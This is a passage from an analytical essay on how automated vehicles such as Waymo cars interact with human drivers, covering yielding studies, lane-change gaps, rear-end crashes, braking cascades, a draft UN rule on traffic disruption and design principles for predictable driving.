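The first row partly reflects the design, since a car that always yields will mostly go second. With the car that copied human drivers, people went first in 69% of trials when they had priority and 45% when they did not. With the car that always yielded, they went first in 81% and 72%, so priority made much less difference. However, a crash in a headset can't hurt anyone, which makes people bolder than they would be on a street.

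Broaddus and colleagues also fitted equations, called response maps, that predict a driver's pedal use from both cars' positions over a three-second window ending half a second earlier. In one layout where the rules did not settle who had priority, the modelled driver sped up early when the always-yielding car went first, then braked, waited and sped up again. With the other two versions of the car, the driver simply gave way. Constant yielding may therefore have caused the stop-and-start movement that makes intersections confusing. The maps are weaker evidence than the trial counts. Their reported prediction errors are below 1 on a pedal scale from −1 to 1, but a model that always predicted no pedal use would also have an error of at most 1.

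On open roads, Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 lane changes by human drivers in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of another human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of the human-driven vehicle, and a difference of almost 2 m remained at similar speeds. In 91% of the lane changes in front of the Waymo, however, the gap was not closing, because the driver who cut in was going at least as fast as the Waymo. Gaps under 5 m were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). Both findings make the shorter median gap look less like exploitation, though the researchers stress that drivers cut in faster in front of the Waymo. They acknowledge that a Waymo's longer following distance may create the room for these lane changes. They suggest adding at least 2 m to the buffer, which would create even more room.

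They also ask whether automated vehicles should vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers cannot count on them to yield. This could work because, under the inequality, even a small doubt about q deters a sensible driver. But a vehicle that deliberately acts unpredictably would cause the problem that critics of cautious driving complain about. It is better for the vehicle to take its turn promptly whenever it has priority, while staying ready to stop.

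Reddy and colleagues found a different kind of response at T-junctions. In their simulator, 114 drivers drove on a motorway and a regional road among automated vehicles that followed others at either 1.5 s or 3.5 s. The drivers then had to join or cross a 50 km/h road from a stop sign. The gaps on that road ranged from 3 to 10 s regardless of the vehicles' driving style, so any effect of style on the drivers' choices came mostly from what they had learned earlier in the drive.

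The researchers fitted models of gap acceptance to these choices and used them in a traffic simulation with up to 75% automated vehicles. Delays on the side road grew with the share of automated vehicles. They were longest when drivers could recognise automated vehicles that followed closely, and when there were many automated vehicles that kept long distances. Simulations that left out the change in drivers' behaviour underestimated the delays by up to 75%. Accepting shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles would have reduced the delays, so automated vehicles must have made drivers more hesitant in at least some conditions.

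Long following distances can cause delays in another way. Cars that pass a junction exactly 3.5 s apart, or about 1,030 an hour, never leave a gap of 4.1 s, the standard American critical gap for a left turn off a major road. If the same number of cars arrived at random, about three in ten gaps would be at least that long. A following distance that protects each automated vehicle can therefore leave side-street drivers without a usable gap, and some of them will eventually take one that is too short.

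### The driver behind

Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected of human drivers, a smaller reduction than the 96% for intersection crashes. The rear-end reduction seems to come almost entirely from Waymo's cars not running into others, so it may not refute the complaint. About half of the 169 rear-end crashes expected of human drivers, or 85, would involve the benchmark driver being hit from behind. Jang's striking-to-struck ratio of 0.12 suggests that the Waymo car was hit from behind in about 79 of Waymo's 88 crashes.

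Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure drops from 85 to about 58, and Waymo's cars get hit about a third more often than human drivers. This calculation is rough, because Jang's ratio covers crashes of all severities and several companies. The insurance institute's count of police-reportable crashes suggests that Waymo's cars are hit less often, although its interval just includes no difference. The data therefore do not rule out that something about Waymo's driving makes rear-end crashes more likely. Even without the correction, the difference is about 20 extra injury crashes, compared with about 260 fewer between vehicles at intersections.

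Abrupt stops by automated vehicles probably cause some rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the automated vehicle the main contributor in 13% of the 53 reportable rear-end crashes across all companies, although it was the striking vehicle in only about 6%. They therefore judged it the main contributor in at least four crashes where another vehicle hit it from behind.

Other rear-end crashes are unrelated to the automated vehicle's caution. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have been in three fatal collisions. In two of them, a driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in standstill traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

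The Denver crash in Westword's headline is a harder case. At about 2:30 p.m. on 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue at the corner of Delaware Street. The car behind it stopped too. A third car then hit the second and pushed it into the Waymo. No one was seriously injured. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo told Axios (*Poll*, 2026) and other outlets that the car had stopped to yield to a pedestrian. According to Westword, the company said the person was waiting at the curb cut and then crossed safely, but one of the drivers had seen nobody crossing. The corner has no marked crosswalk, but Colorado law still requires drivers to yield to pedestrians there. Police cited the third driver for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

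Both accounts can be true. The Waymos in Denver are vans, and a van hides a person at the kerb from the driver behind it. A driver who rarely sees cars stop at unmarked crosswalks will not expect a Waymo to. The vehicle obeyed the law and protected a pedestrian, but it surprised two drivers. It should still stop next time, though it could stop differently. Westword did not report how hard it braked.

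Hard braking matters because it becomes more severe as it passes down a line of cars. Suppose two human drivers follow an automated vehicle at 50 km/h, with one second between vehicles, and each driver needs 1.5 s to respond to the vehicle ahead. Each driver then has 7 m less to stop in than the vehicle in front.

| Automated vehicle brakes at | Next driver must brake at | Third driver must brake at |
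|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | 9.4 m/s² |
| 5 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² | Cannot stop |

A car can brake at about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. If an automated vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² while two drivers in line behind it are following too closely, as many people do, the first driver can stop but the second can't, as happened in Denver. If it brakes at 2 m/s², both can stop.

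A short start followed by a stop causes similar problems at low speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report in which a Waymo moved off at a green light, stopped for a pedestrian in the marked crosswalk, and was still stationary when the car that had waited behind it hit it. Suppose the automated vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², moving 1.3 m in total. A driver who sets off with the spacing and timing that Wang and colleagues measured behind automated vehicles, and then takes 1.5 s to react, hits it at about 13 km/h. With the spacing and timing they measured behind human-driven vehicles, the same driver stops with more than a metre to spare. If drivers do follow automated vehicles more closely at lights because they expect them to move off smoothly, a false start is more dangerous for an automated vehicle than for a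 human-driven one.

### The UN rule on disrupting traffic

The new UN rules include a provision, paragraph 6.1.2.3 in the draft, against unreasonable disruption of traffic. Read strictly, it could count against any car that makes others slow down, including one waiting to turn left. In April 2026, in a document published by UNECE, Britain proposed changing the guidance to clarify that the provision allows normal interaction with traffic, even where other road users have to adjust their speed. Its examples are joining from an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn. The wider guidance document was on the agenda for the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

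This means that the driverless car in the example turn may hold up the driver behind while it waits for the gap it needs. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "unreasonable". The gaps the car rejected are a better test than a fixed time limit, because the wait for an 8 s gap depends on the traffic. A car that waits 30 s because no 8 s gap has appeared is driving normally, but one that lets a 12 s gap go by with an empty crosswalk is disrupting traffic for no benefit. The gap rule then sets the shortest gap the car may use, and the disruption rule discourages the manufacturer from adding a large margin to it.

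A car that stops in the middle of an intersection and stays there is much harder to excuse. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes an empty Cruise car that did this in San Francisco for no apparent reason. Drivers honked and steered around it, and the stop made no one safer.

### Being cautious and predictable

Most of the conflict between caution and predictability disappears if the vehicle acts early on cautious assumptions. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 48 m to stop, so it has to start slowing before it is clear whether a person at the kerb will cross. If it has slowed to 35 km/h and the person clearly stays put, it can accelerate again at 1.5 m/s² and lose less than a second. If the person steps out, it continues braking at the same gentle rate. The driver behind sees brake lights and a slowly closing gap several seconds before the car stops.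 If the car starts braking only once the person is clearly going to cross, it has to brake at 4 or 5 m/s². Parked cars will sometimes hide the person until the last moment, and then the automated car should brake as hard as it needs to, even if another vehicle is close behind.

Signalling helps most when the driver behind cannot see the reason for a stop. Turn indicators should come on before the car slows for a turn, so that following drivers know why it is braking. The marker lamps now under discussion at the UN would also warn them that the vehicle may stop for things they cannot see. But Soni's and Trende's experiments suggest that people are more likely to cut in when they can recognise a vehicle as automated, so the lamps may make stops less surprising but cutting in more common.

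An automated car should finish its checks before it moves, and then commit. At an all-way stop, it should come to a full stop and then take its turn without inching forward, because other drivers judge from a car's movement whether it is about to go. Broaddus and colleagues cite video research by Brown and colleagues (2023) showing that automated vehicles sometimes fail to proceed when others have yielded to them. When that happens, everyone has to work out again who goes next. The car should also commit to a left turn once the gap and the crosswalk are clear, and stop only if someone's safety requires it. Creeping forward is still justified when a truck blocks the view, but a car that does it routinely leads oncoming drivers and the driver behind to expect it to go.

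A driverless car that waits at a stop line 10 m behind its usual waiting position takes 5.8 s instead of 4.2 s to clear the conflict point, so the gap it needs at 50 km/h grows from 8.0 to 9.6 s. However, it is not left in the middle of the intersection when the lights change, and if it has a fault or loses its connection, it is in an ordinary queue. Waiting at the line is better when traffic is so heavy that a gap is unlikely during the green phase, or when the street beyond the turn is full. On a quieter street, the car can move up to the usual waiting position as human drivers do, provided that its software can always finish the turn or drive clear without input from a remote assistant.
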